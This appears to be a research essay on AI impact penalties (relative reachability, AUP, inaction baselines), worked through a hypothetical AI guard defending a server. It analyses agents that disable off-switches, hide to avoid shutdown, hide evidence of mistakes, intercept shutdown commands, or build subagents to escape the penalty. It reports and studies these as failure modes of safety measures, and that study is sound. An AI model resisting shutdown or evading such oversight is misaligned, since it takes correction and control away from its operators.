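Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend concealment, but for a different reason. They would put the AI in a sealed box so that people outside cannot tell whether it is active, and any visible effect must come from its decisions rather than its existence. That removes the difference between an idle agent and an absent one, but a hidden guard cannot deter attackers. They also fear that people might report and discuss even a minor action by an AI, and that this would affect policy and the future of AI. In that case, no penalty weight would be both safe and useful. News of a foiled attack could easily have such effects.

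A world without the agent also depends on what people would have done about its absence. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably just try again. Similarly, a company whose guard failed to start might install another. If that replacement would have blocked the attack, the baseline is B. Blocking then incurs no penalty and standing by incurs λ/3 per step, which is how most people would want a guard to be penalized. Armstrong and Levinstein, however, treat the second attempt as a complication and discuss how to keep the AI from taking it into account.

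### The asteroid and the laser

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also makes the most ambitious attempt to get protection from low-impact systems. In its example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied the coordinates. A single AI with the paper's penalty would not supply them, because the asteroid hits Earth in the world where the AI was never switched on, and saving the planet would therefore count as an enormous impact.

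They therefore divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to output the correct x-coordinate, and she has to keep her impact low only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the y-coordinate and the laser misses, so a correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. In fact, both are almost certain to be on, so the laser receives both numbers and deflects the asteroid. Alice can be nearly sure that Bob is on and still give the right answer, because she is indifferent to what happens in worlds where he is.

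The scheme exploits the fact that several AIs can each have a low impact but a large one together, which Armstrong and Levinstein list elsewhere as a weakness of their approach. For the guarded server, one agent might identify the attacker's account and another might supply the key needed to lock it, with neither piece useful alone.

Readers of *high impact from low impact*, a blog version of the idea, found several problems. One pointed out that an AI might withhold its coordinate if it thinks the other is likely enough to arrive by some other route. Another imagined an AI that runs a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, and sells only to people who wouldn't withdraw their money before the asteroid hits. In the world that the AI uses to measure its impact, those people lose nothing. The plain initial inaction baseline has the same gap. An agent that has saved the server can wipe its disks without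 penalty, because the attacker would have destroyed them anyway.

A follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, describes what it calls a critical flaw. Alice could build a robot that outputs the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else, possibly dangerous, if he is on. Her penalty covers only the first case. The post proposes also requiring that a superintelligent observer who studied Alice's output be unable to tell that it depended on whether Bob was on. A robot that met this requirement would presumably behave the same in both cases, and so be as safe with Bob on as with Bob off. The post says this idea still has holes.

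The scheme also needs Alice and Bob to stay unaware of each other. If they were robots that could move around and see each other operating, Armstrong and Levinstein expect that the robots' behaviour would become undefined, since each would have to explain away what it saw. Two sealed boxes that each output one number can deal with an asteroid, but defenders of a computer network usually have to watch the same traffic and would soon notice each other.

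Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's methods avoids the need for a second AI by changing the baseline. To get good stock-market advice, they would have the AI keep its impact low given that its owners later announce a tenfold gain. The baseline is then a world in which the owners got rich by luck. Similarly, a guard could compare its world with one in which the server happened to survive, and be penalized only for whatever else it had changed. They add that success without the AI must not be too unlikely, because otherwise the baseline world would itself be strange. In the guarded-server example, the attack always succeeds unless the agent blocks it, so no such world exists.

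## Comparing with doing nothing at this step

At every step, the stepwise inaction baseline keeps the agent's earlier actions and replaces only the latest one with a noop. After the agent has saved the server, the comparison world therefore contains a saved server too.

When the agent blocks in the guarded-server example, the world moves from I to B, whereas the noop would have moved it to D. With undiscounted reachability and an all-changes measure, the deviation at that step is

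(|0 − 0| + |0 − 1| + |1 − 1|)/3 = 1/3

The initial inaction baseline gives the same penalty but applies it at every later step, whereas here it applies only once. The noop keeps the world in B, so leaving the server alone adds no penalty, while destroying it adds another λ/3. If the designer gives a one-off reward r for blocking, the agent ends up with r − λ/3 if it then leaves the server alone and r − 2λ/3 if it destroys the server. The agent blocks when r is above λ/3 and has no reason to undo the block afterwards, however long the run lasts.

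Turner and colleagues adopted this baseline for AUP so that a single action isn't penalized repeatedly and inaction carries no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues add that the agent is penalized for each transition when it receives the reward for it, so it has no later penalty to avoid by undoing the effects. In their experiments in the Vase environment, every penalty with the stepwise baseline performed well, including the all-changes measures that had led the agent to put the vase back under initial inaction. Full AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests.

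This baseline is also more practical, because the agent can compute it from the previous state alone, without knowing how many steps have passed or what the attacker would have done over a year without resistance.

The penalty for the noop is always zero because the actual state and the baseline state are then the same, so the agent is never penalized for failing to defend. In AUP this holds even if the attack only succeeds with some probability p, since the penalty compares the noop's expected values with themselves. The penalty for blocking is also the same however likely the attack is to succeed. If the agent averages reachability over both outcomes of the noop, blocking gives up state I, which the agent could have kept with probability 1 − p, and gains state B, which the agent would have lost with probability p. An all-changes measure adds the two, so the deviation is 1/3 for every p.

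### Early and last-moment defence

Suppose the agent gets a warning, in a new state W where the attacker is one step further from success. The noop takes the world from W to I and then from I to D, and the agent can block in either W or I. Suppose also that the penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 for every step the server is intact. From B the agent can achieve 1/(1 − γ) on this goal. It can achieve the same from I, because it could still block there, but nothing from D. At γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, 1/(1 − γ) is 250.

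Without inaction rollouts, blocking in W carries no penalty, because the baseline is I and the agent's prospects are 250 both there and after blocking. If the agent waits and blocks in I, the last moment it can save the server, the baseline is D and the agent is penalized for a deviation of the full 250.

Turner and colleagues found this gap when considering shutdown. In their example, the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, and the agent shuts down unless it disables the off-switch within the first two steps. By their calculation, disabling the switch at the first step brings a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it at the second. Comparing with being shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats this calculation. On a strict count,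 the small penalty should be 0, as in the server example, because an agent that waits one step is still on during that step.

Neither text is about attackers, so applying the calculation to an attack is an inference. But in both cases, something will ruin the auxiliary goals unless the agent acts in time.

The experiments confirm the gap for shutdown. In the off-switch environment, which Turner and colleagues call Correction, a yellow light comes on one step before shutdown. Model-free AUP, which has no rollouts, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and at those values the agent never finishes its task. The full AUP planner, with rollouts up to step nine, did not disable the switch.

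A low penalty for early resistance is a fault when the agent should accept shutdown. It also encourages a guard to act hastily, though it may look like a benefit in that case. A guard that waits in W to check whether the intruder is real risks a penalty of 250λ, while one that blocks on the first suspicion incurs no penalty for this goal.

With inaction rollouts, blocking in W receives the same penalty as blocking in I. If the agent blocks in W, the rollout from B keeps the server intact, while the rollout from I ends in D, so comparing them at a later step gives a penalty of 250. A designer who adds rollouts to stop the agent from resisting its owners therefore also makes it incur the full penalty for resisting an attacker early.

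The rollout has to be long enough to reach the end of the attack. Turner and colleagues report that its length made no difference to their results as long as it covered the relevant interaction, but their episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Naiff and Goel list choosing a long enough window as one of the main problems with this kind of baseline. If the comparison is at a single later step, an attack that succeeds after that step has no effect on the penalty. With the weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use, the deviation shrinks gradually the earlier the attack is blocked. Blocking k steps before the last moment gives a deviation of 250γᵏ, which is 249 for one step and about 4.5 for a thousand. Early defence against a slow intrusion therefore incurs only a small penalty, even with rollouts.

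Two details of the measure can change these figures. In its undiscounted, all-changes form, relative reachability hides the effect of timing in such a small example. It gives a penalty of 1/4 for blocking in either state, because blocking in W also gives up the chance to visit I. AUP's scaling instead magnifies the effect. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by what the agent could still achieve after a noop, which is 250 in W but only 1 in I, where the noop loses the server. With rollouts and this division, the penalty for blocking is about λ in W and about 250λ in I. Auxiliary goals that don't depend on the server would add to both divisors and reduce the difference.

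### Damage that would have happened anyway

In state I, the agent could also destroy the server itself. This would lead to D, as would the noop, so the deviation is zero under any of the measures. If the agent's task gives it any reason to destroy the server, such as a small reward for saving electricity, it will do so rather than stand by.

Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem in their own proposal. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. At any point, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

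Rollouts extend this licence to damage that lies further in the future. In the example with a warning, and with rollouts compared at a step after the attack, the deviations are:

| Action | Without rollouts | With rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Block in W | 0 | 250 |
| Destroy the server in W | 250 | 0 |
| Block in I | 250 | 250 |
| Destroy the server in I | 0 | 0 |

In W without rollouts, the agent gets no penalty for blocking and a large one for destroying a server it could still have saved. Rollouts reverse this, so that blocking gets the large penalty and destroying the server gets none, because they simulate a future in which the agent never blocks. The weighted average of Krakovna and colleagues gives nearly the same result, except that destroying the server a step early has a deviation of 1 instead of 0.

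Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can damage the server without penalty only until the attack has been blocked. After that, the baseline contains an intact server, so the agent is penalised for damaging it. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent could damage the server without penalty for the rest of the run.

The agent's own forecast determines which damage counts as unavoidable. A guard that wrongly predicts a successful attack can wreck a server that was never in danger without penalty. This error could not appear in the gridworld studies, because the agents that used this baseline with rollouts had perfect models of what would happen if they did nothing.

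### Hands off the wheel

If doing nothing incurs no penalty and blocking the attack does, the penalty can only push a defender towards doing nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that the stepwise baseline may favour inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act". They imagine an agent that is driving a car and concludes that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Their warning is part of a list of drawbacks of different baselines for penalizing side effects during training, not an experimental result.

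SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark, contains something close to an attacker. In this gridworld, patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules, and some levels have a "spawner" that keeps producing new cells at random. These can disrupt the patterns the agent has to build. In one such level, they describe the best strategy as first pushing crates around the spawner to fence it in. An agent with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and an all-changes measure would probably be penalized for the fence, because the cells would have spread without it, and it would receive no penalty for letting them spread.

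Lindner and colleagues argue more generally that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a system that must stay in control continuously, such as a car on a highway. They consider this especially serious for the stepwise baseline, which assumes at every step that the agent stops acting. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They conclude that designers need to solve this before they can use such penalties for continuous control.

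A network defence often needs continuous control too. In the guarded-server example, one block locks the attacker out for good. Suppose instead that the attacker tries again at every step, and the server survives only as long as the agent keeps blocking. There are now two states, I and D. Blocking keeps the world in I, and without rollouts the all-changes deviation is

(|1 − 0| + |1 − 1|)/2 = 1/2

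The agent incurs a penalty of λ/2 at every step of the defence, so it no longer has the advantage of being penalised only once. If the designer offers a one-off reward for the first block, the agent will collect it and then stop blocking. This has the same result as putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but it requires no action from the agent.

Rollouts affect sustained defence in the opposite way from the early block. After blocking once, the agent does nothing for the rest of the rollout, so the server is destroyed one step later than it would have been otherwise. At a later step, the server is destroyed whether or not the agent blocked, so the deviation is zero. The agent then gets no penalty for sustained defence, but it also gets none for almost everything else it might do to the server. Similarly, every rollout on the winding road ends in a crash, so the agent gets almost no penalty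 for steering or for damaging the car.

The warning about inaction therefore applies best to defences with a lasting effect, such as a lockout or a fence, and to sustained defence without rollouts. With rollouts, sustained defence has the other problem, which is that the penalty hardly changes whatever the agent does.

### The door and the red light

Some attacks use an opening that the defender made. Vika gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, strangers can come in. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues formalized in 2020, wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door.

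With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because a rollout in which it does nothing afterwards ends with an open door and a broken vase. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the same damage, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing the door doesn't remove the earlier penalty.

The same thing can happen to a server. Suppose an agent must open a port to install an update, and an attacker will come in through the port and destroy the server unless the agent closes it at the next step. Count the loss of the server as one unit of deviation, and compare rollouts at a step after the attack. The penalties, including the one for opening the port, are:

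| What the agent does next | Stepwise, losses-only | Stepwise, all-changes | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the port open | λ | λ | λ at every step after the attack |
| Closes the port | λ | 2λ | 0 |

The figures for the initial inaction baseline require no rollouts. This baseline is a world in which the agent never opened the port, so the server is intact. The agent is penalized for as long as its actual server is wrecked, and it can avoid the penalty by closing the port.

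With the stepwise baseline, a losses-only measure makes the agent indifferent to whether the port stays open. An all-changes measure gives it a reason to leave the port open, because closing it saves a server that would otherwise have been compromised, and the measure penalises that as it would any other defence. Leaving out the rollouts doesn't help, because the agent is then penalised neither for opening the port, which it could still close, nor for letting the attacker in.

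Vika's other example is a car on a straight road. The agent has to accelerate to start moving, and the car then continues at a constant speed. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. When the agent accelerates, it is penalized for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not it later stops. After that, running the light is the default and brings no further penalty, while braking probably would. A defender can face the same problem after starting a countermeasure that runs by itself, such as a script that blocks one address after another. If the script is about to cut off a hospital, the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop it.

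In the comments, Stuart Armstrong took the pedestrian as evidence that a penalty needs some understanding of what things mean, because killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is not. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether it concerns a pedestrian or a pigeon. Deciding how much each effect matters is the job of the deviation measure, and hitting the pedestrian removes more options. For the port, this means that no better way of valuing the server will fix the problem. If the server counts for ten times as much, all the penalties in the table rise tenfold, and the agent still has no reason to close the port. (Armstrong also argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent's choices inconsistent over time.)

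Part of the problem is that the rollout assumes the agent will do nothing more. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. An agent that always closes the port afterwards still gets a penalty of λ for opening it, so it won't install an update worth less than λ. Lindner and colleagues suggest rollouts that follow the agent's actual policy after the action. Opening the port would then carry no penalty for an agent whose policy is to close it. With a losses-only measure, closing it would carry no penalty either, while an agent that left it open would be penalized λ. With an all-changes measure, both policies would be penalized λ, so the agent would still be indifferent between them.

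The door and the red light are worked examples, and the gridworld studies report no experiments on them. Even so, they led Krakovna to change her recommendation. Her earlier paper with colleagues proposed a version of the stepwise baseline, while the 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction since the start.

### Which effects the agent should undo

Closing the door is a kind of offsetting that people want. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish it from putting the vase back on the belt by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, so it should undo the effects of opening it. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking, so it should not undo that effect.

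By this test, a guard should close the port it opened for an update but should not undo a successful block. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to close the port or undo the block. The initial inaction baseline can give it a reason to do both, unless the task reward offsets the penalty on the block.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent should leave alone the events that follow from reaching the goal in the graph, but it may undo other effects. If the goal is to stop the attacker, the server's survival follows from it, but the open port does not. The agent would need to have such a graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how the method would work for tasks with no distinct goal state, which include guarding a server indefinitely.

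Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing for those steps. Within that window, this is the same as an initial inaction baseline. If the window covers both opening and closing the port, the agent has a reason to close it. But the agent also has a reason to undo a rescue within the window, and it ignores damage that occurs after the window ends. Naiff and Goel think that short-term offsetting may do little harm even when it is undesirable. This seems doubtful for a guard, because an agent needs only one step to destroy a server it has just saved.

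### Restarting the comparison at each reward

Vika's hybrid baseline restarts the inaction baseline at each task reward, which removes the agent's reason to undo a rewarded rescue. It can also give the agent a reason to close doors, because until the first reward it compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. After a reward, the hybrid applies noops from the rewarded state, so it includes whatever an attacker does next. In the comments, Vika corrected a summary that had used the last rewarded state itself as the baseline. That would be a starting-state baseline, which would again give the agent a reason to resist every change.

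This works well in the store example. The agent gets its reward when it reaches the store, and by then it has either closed the door or left it open. If it left the door open, the damage shows up in the comparison of rollouts at the end.

The result for the port depends on when the designer rewards the update. If the reward comes after the agent has had the chance to close the port, the hybrid works as it does for the door. If it comes as soon as the update is installed, the baseline restarts while the port is still open. The agent receives a penalty of λ at the restart for the coming attack, and from then on the baseline includes the attacker getting in. Under an all-changes measure, closing the port would then add a penalty of λ at every step, because the server would survive in the actual world but not in the baseline. The agent will leave the port open unless its task gives it a strong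 enough reason to close it. To prevent this, the designer would have to withhold the reward until the agent had closed the port.

The hybrid assumes that rewards are rare. If a guard earned a reward for every step in which the server is intact, its baseline would restart at every step, making the hybrid the same as the stepwise baseline with rollouts. A designer can therefore reward each step of safety or restart the comparison at each reward, but doing both brings back the open-port problem.

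## Penalizing losses only, or all changes

Two guards with the same baseline can receive different penalties for the same defence. Under either inaction baseline, an all-changes measure gives blocking the attack a deviation of 1/3, because it counts the saved server as a gain. A losses-only measure gives a deviation of 0, because the guard can still reach D by destroying the server itself.

At a deviation of 0, the penalty leaves the agent indifferent between blocking the attack and standing by, so its choice depends only on the task reward. Even a tiny reward for a saved server will make it block, and even a tiny loss of reward, such as from a one-step delay in its other work, will make it stand by. With a measure that penalizes all changes, the reward for a saved server has to exceed λ/3, and under the initial inaction baseline it has to do so at every step. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge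 that penalizing absolute differences can impede desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does.

A losses-only measure also depends on how likely the attack is. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability p, and the agent averages over both outcomes of the noop. Under the stepwise baseline, blocking gives up only the chance that the world would have stayed in I, so the losses-only deviation is (1 − p)/3. That is 0.03 for an attack that succeeds nine times in ten and 0.3 for one that succeeds once in ten. The all-changes deviation is 1/3 in both cases. Counting only losses is therefore better for a guard that has to act on suspicion, because the penalty for blocking is larger when the attack is less likely to succeed.

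### A lock that nobody can undo

The zero depends on a detail of the example that no security engineer would want, namely that the guard can still destroy the server after locking the attacker out. Suppose the lockout also seals the server, so that the agent can no longer reach D from B. With undiscounted relative reachability, the deviations are:

| Baseline | What the agent does | Losses-only | All-changes |
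|---|---|---|---|
| Either inaction baseline | Stands by | 0 | 0 |
| Either inaction baseline | Blocks, could still destroy the server | 0 | 1/3 |
| Either inaction baseline | Blocks and seals | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Starting-state | Stands by | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Starting-state | Blocks, could still destroy the server | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Starting-state | Blocks and seals | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Sealing adds 1/3 to the deviation for blocking under every baseline and both measures. Relative reachability counts states whether or not anybody wants them, so an agent that makes it impossible to ruin the server is penalized for losing an option. Under the starting-state baseline, this removes the motive to defend, because permanently saving the server incurs the same penalty as losing it.

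An agent that can choose between the two defences will therefore pick the weaker one, unless the designer makes the reward for the seal at least λ/3 higher. The weaker defence leaves the guard able to wreck the server, so anyone who takes over the guard can wreck it too.

Under the initial inaction baseline, sealing the server does prevent offsetting, because the agent can't smash the server afterwards to bring the world back in line with the baseline. But the agent then incurs the penalty for as long as it runs. Over T steps, it will block only if a one-off reward exceeds λT/3 with a losses-only measure, or 2λT/3 with an all-changes measure.

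The pattern is the same when the penalty uses auxiliary goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues generated their goals by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the ruined server has a higher reward than the intact one under about half of these goals. The all-changes deviation for blocking, averaged over many goals and in units of 1/(1 − γ), is 1/6 without the seal and 1/3 with it. The losses-only deviation rises from almost zero to 1/6.

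Giving the states unequal weights would fix this. If D has weight w, the losses-only deviation for a sealed defence under an inaction baseline is w, so setting w to zero removes the penalty for the defence. The designer has then specified that a ruined server is not worth preserving as an option. This is easy to do for one server, but a general penalty was supposed to spare designers from listing bad outcomes one by one.

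### Who disables the off-switch

So far the losses-only measure looks better for a guard. Turner and colleagues chose the all-changes measure for AUP anyway, for a reason related to people's ability to correct the agent. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. It could hide in the factory, stay on and keep earning its task reward. Hiding improves its prospects on every auxiliary goal compared with being off, so a losses-only measure would not penalize it.

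The Correction environment tests whether an agent lets itself be shut down. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, which gives it a score of −1 once the hidden penalty is included. The best possible score is 0, which it gets by accepting shutdown and leaving the task undone.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own penalties in the same environment under the name Survival Incentive. Together the two studies cover most of the combinations:

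| Measure and baseline | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, all-changes, stepwise | leaves the switch alone | not run |
| Attainable utility, losses-only, stepwise | disables it | not run |
| Attainable utility, all-changes, initial inaction | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses-only, initial inaction | not run | disables it |
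| Relative reachability, all-changes, initial inaction | not run | leaves the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, losses-only, initial inaction | disables it | disables it |
| Unreachability, initial inaction | not run | leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, all-changes, starting-state | disables it | leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses-only, starting-state | not run | leaves the switch alone |
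| Relative reachability, either form, starting-state | not run | leaves the switch alone |

In the table, every attainable-utility or relative-reachability agent with an inaction baseline disabled the switch if its measure counted only losses and left it alone if the measure also counted gains. This held for both the stepwise and initial inaction baselines. Counting gains is not enough on its own, because model-free AUP, which the table leaves out, counts them but has no rollouts, and it disabled the switch. The cleanest comparison is between full AUP and its losses-only variant, since both are planners with the same perfect model, auxiliary values and λ. Turner and colleagues predicted that relative reachability would pass all five of their tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The all-changes result of Krakovna and colleagues supports the part of that prediction about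 gains.

Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results for this environment because their method for computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world, and this environment is stochastic. They also kept the best of eight penalty weights, so the losses-only agents must have disabled the switch at all eight, which ranged from 0.1 to 300.

Unreachability passes although it counts no gains. This is probably for the same reason that the penalty for the sealed server was high. An agent that disables the switch can no longer reach the baseline state, in which the agent is off, so unreachability takes its maximum value of 1. Relative reachability would count that state as one loss among all the states of the board, which may be too small to matter at any of the eight weights.

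The studies disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent leaves the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ is above 1, and they tested it at 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues could pick weights far above 1, so the weights may explain the difference, although the two studies scale their penalties differently.

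### Owners and attackers at the switch

Neither study put an attacker at the switch. What the results imply for a guard under attack rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A shutdown is a change that another actor makes to the agent.
2. A measure that makes it free to resist an attacker also makes it free to resist a shutdown.
3. A measure that charges for resisting a shutdown also charges for resisting an attacker who disables the agent.

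If all three hold, neither a losses-only measure nor an all-changes measure will penalize a guard for resisting its owner without also penalizing it for defending itself.

The first premise is true in Correction, where shutdown is an event in the environment that the agent can foresee and prevent. It need not be true elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues note that their pattern does not hold in Safe Interruptibility, another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues. AUP also assumes that an agent that is off cannot make any progress on an auxiliary goal. A designer could let some of these goals still give reward after shutdown, such as one that depends only on whether the server is intact. Both shutdown and resisting it would then change less.

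The second premise is nearly true of losses-only measures. The exception is an agent that permanently prevents its own shutdown, because it loses the off state, just as the guard that sealed the server lost D. The designer could add a penalty for touching the switch to the task reward, but that would not cover hiding in the factory or any other evasion the designer did not foresee.

Turner has endorsed something close to the third premise. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 forum post in which he proposed AUP, contains a theorem that an agent accepts shutdown whenever the scaled penalty for avoiding it exceeds what the agent could gain by staying on. He says the theorem applies "to any environmental dynamics which may disable the agent", and he counts this as a success because it removes the drive towards self-protection that people fear in advanced AI. The theorem therefore also covers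 an intruder who is about to kill the guard's process.

The penalty is larger when the guard defends itself than when it defends the server. Suppose the guard has 30 auxiliary goals, and only one concerns the server. If the attacker wants only the server, blocking him changes the attainable value of one goal. If he disables the guard, the attainable values of all 30 fall to zero, so the penalty for resisting him can be 30 times as large. With few goals, the penalty for saving the server depends on which goals happen to be drawn. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled AUP up to large environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects. A guard with a single goal might receive a large penalty or none for saving the server, but it would almost always be penalized for saving itself.

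### Telling the owner from the intruder

An operator-only channel could break the symmetry. Suppose the operator can cut the guard's power from a locked room, and the guard cannot prevent this. The designer can then use a losses-only measure, which does not penalize most defences. But the guard may still influence whether the operator wants to use the switch, for instance by hiding evidence of its mistakes, and a losses-only measure would not penalize it for staying on that way. An attacker who gets into the room can also turn the guard off, and the guard cannot stop them.

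A signed shutdown command would let the measure distinguish the owner from an attacker, because the signature would be part of the state. The measure could ignore gains until a valid command arrives and count them afterward. But the guard could then intercept the message before it arrives without being penalized. To prevent this, the designer would have to count gains whenever the inaction rollout contains a valid command, so the rule would depend on the guard's forecast of what its owner is about to do. It would also depend on the signing key staying secret, because the guard would be penalized for resisting an attacker who had stolen it.

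The designer could also keep the all-changes measure and use the task reward to make the distinction, but then the form of the reward matters. Suppose the penalty uses the stepwise baseline without AUP's scaling, and its single auxiliary goal is worth 1 for each step in which the guard is running and the server is intact. At γ = 0.996, blocking a last-moment attack incurs a penalty of 250λ, and so does resisting a last-moment shutdown. If the guard also earns a task reward of ρ for each such step, it loses about 250ρ by doing nothing in either case. It will therefore fight the attacker if ρ is above λ, but it will also fight its owner under the same condition.

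A one-off reward for each blocked attack avoids this, since resisting a shutdown earns nothing. If the reward is only slightly above 250λ, the prospect of future attacks adds little to the value of staying on. But the guard regains a motive to resist shutdown if the designer sets the reward well above that as a precaution, or if the guard expects hundreds of attacks. The reward signal must also distinguish attacks from shutdowns, which is hard when intruders use stolen administrator accounts.

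### Arming before the attack

Most defence is preparation. Before anybody attacks, a guard collects access rights, installs tools and reserves computing power, all of which make it more capable. A losses-only measure doesn't penalize these steps unless the guard gives something up to take them. All-changes AUP does penalize them, as Turner intended.

His reason is that the same few means, such as having resources and staying switched on, help with nearly every goal, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. If the designers have misspecified the agent's goal, those means make it dangerous and hard to correct. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* he therefore aims to neutralize the drives to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, and he objects that relative reachability does not seem to restrain them. His later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*,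 centers on whether people can build capable agents that do not seek power on their own account, even without a full solution to alignment.

The penalty for preparing now depends on whether the guard could still prepare later. Suppose a guard has ten auxiliary goals, one per machine, and each goal is worth 1 for every step in which the guard controls that machine. It controls four machines, and an administrator account would give it the other six. If the account stays available, a guard that does nothing now can still take it at the next step, so taking it now adds only about 1 to each of six goals. After AUP's scaling, the penalty is about 0.002λ. If an attacker is about to change the password, a guard that does nothing permanently loses the chance to take the account. Taking it now then adds about 249 to each of the six goals, and the scaled penalty is about 1.5λ. With Turner and colleagues'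 λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 1.0, which equals the entire reward for a task in their experiments.

So quiet preparation can incur almost no penalty, while the same step in an emergency can incur a penalty larger than the reward for the job. Self-protection works similarly. In another example from the 2018 post, the agent at first thinks a shutdown very unlikely, so disabling its off-switch carries only a light penalty. Once it sees a person getting the switch ready, it is compared with a world in which it is off, and the penalty becomes prohibitive. A guard can therefore harden itself with little penalty before a threat appears, but an agent with any reason to stay on can also disable its off-switch with little penalty, long before its owner thinks of using it.

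The 2018 version of AUP would probably be stricter about small gains. It measures penalties against the effect of making one paperclip, and a one-step head start on six machines could be large on that scale. Turner conjectures that an agent with this penalty would make only the minimal improvements its task requires. He also lists self-improvement among the open flaws, because his framework can't treat it formally.

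Penalizing only gains is the worst option for a guard, though a designer worried mainly about power might consider it. In the guarded-server example with the stepwise baseline, blocking the attack creates a gain and incurs a penalty of λ/3, with or without the seal. Destroying the rescued server creates only a loss, so it incurs no penalty.

An attacker has no such penalty and can accumulate access and computing power freely. In 2019 Turner asked readers of LessWrong for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* and listed several himself, including that competition gives developers a motive to cut corners on safety measures, particularly those that add computation or training time. If people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, he wrote, the first person to set the penalty too low or discard it "ends the game". He was describing a world that depends on everybody's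 restraint, but the worry applies directly to a guard with an all-changes penalty. The guard is penalized for each attempt to keep up with the attacker, most heavily when the chance to do so is about to disappear.

The same page quotes an objection from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that is more fundamental than the one about competition. He would like AI systems to negotiate, help design and enforce agreements to avoid technological risks, and predict and manage the effects of AI itself, in a world that may change ever faster. He asks in what sense the terrible outcomes would have a higher objective impact than the behaviour people want from such systems. In the guarded-server example with an inaction baseline and an all-changes measure, the terrible outcome has an impact of 0 and the rescue has an impact of 1/3.

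## Whose options the penalty measures

The reachability table for the guarded server lists what the guard can bring about from each state. It leaves out what the attacker or the customers can bring about, because relative reachability and AUP measure only the agent's own prospects. Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical", meaning that the result depends on whose abilities go into the formula.

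An attack can therefore do great harm without changing the guard's penalty. Suppose an attacker changes every customer's password, and the guard could change them back using an administrator account. The guard can still reach every state it could reach before, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of zero under every baseline, even though the customers can no longer log in. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about people who share a space with somebody else's AI assistant. A state can stay reachable even when those people can no longer reach it through their own actions.

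The penalty can also miss harm that happens far from the agent. In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Turner said that AUP would not register vases breaking on the other side of the planet, because they would never show up in the agent's optimal values. An attack on people far from the guard might barely register for the same reason. This depends on what the states and goals describe. If each state described the whole world, permanently breaking a vase would make every state with that vase intact unreachable, however far away the vase was. But no designer can list the states of the whole world, and goals that depend only on what the agent observes will leave out distant people.

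The penalty also leaves out the attacker's losses. Under an inaction baseline, the all-changes deviation of 1/3 for blocking counts the server that the guard saves, but not the access that the attacker loses. Then wiping the attacker's computers would raise the guard's penalty only if the guard's states or goals covered those computers.

### Handing the defence to a second system

An indexical measure also leaves out the abilities of anything the agent builds. Armstrong (2020) illustrates this with a gridworld in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The task is to get a robot onto a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get a red button pressed. Parts for a second robot, the subagent, are nearby.

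Under the initial inaction baseline, with a measure that penalizes only gains, an agent incurs a penalty for taking the short route to the blue button, because that route passes close to the red button and makes the agent better able to press it. With a high penalty weight, the agent takes a long detour instead. But if it builds a subagent, it can stay where it is and send the subagent down the short route. The agent's own distance from the red button doesn't change, so its penalty is zero.

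This works only if the agent gives up control. If the subagent would obey a shouted order to step onto the red button, the agent could have the button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would return. The subagent generally can't press the red button either. Armstrong describes the result as a shift to limiting whether something happens, rather than limiting the agent's power to do it.

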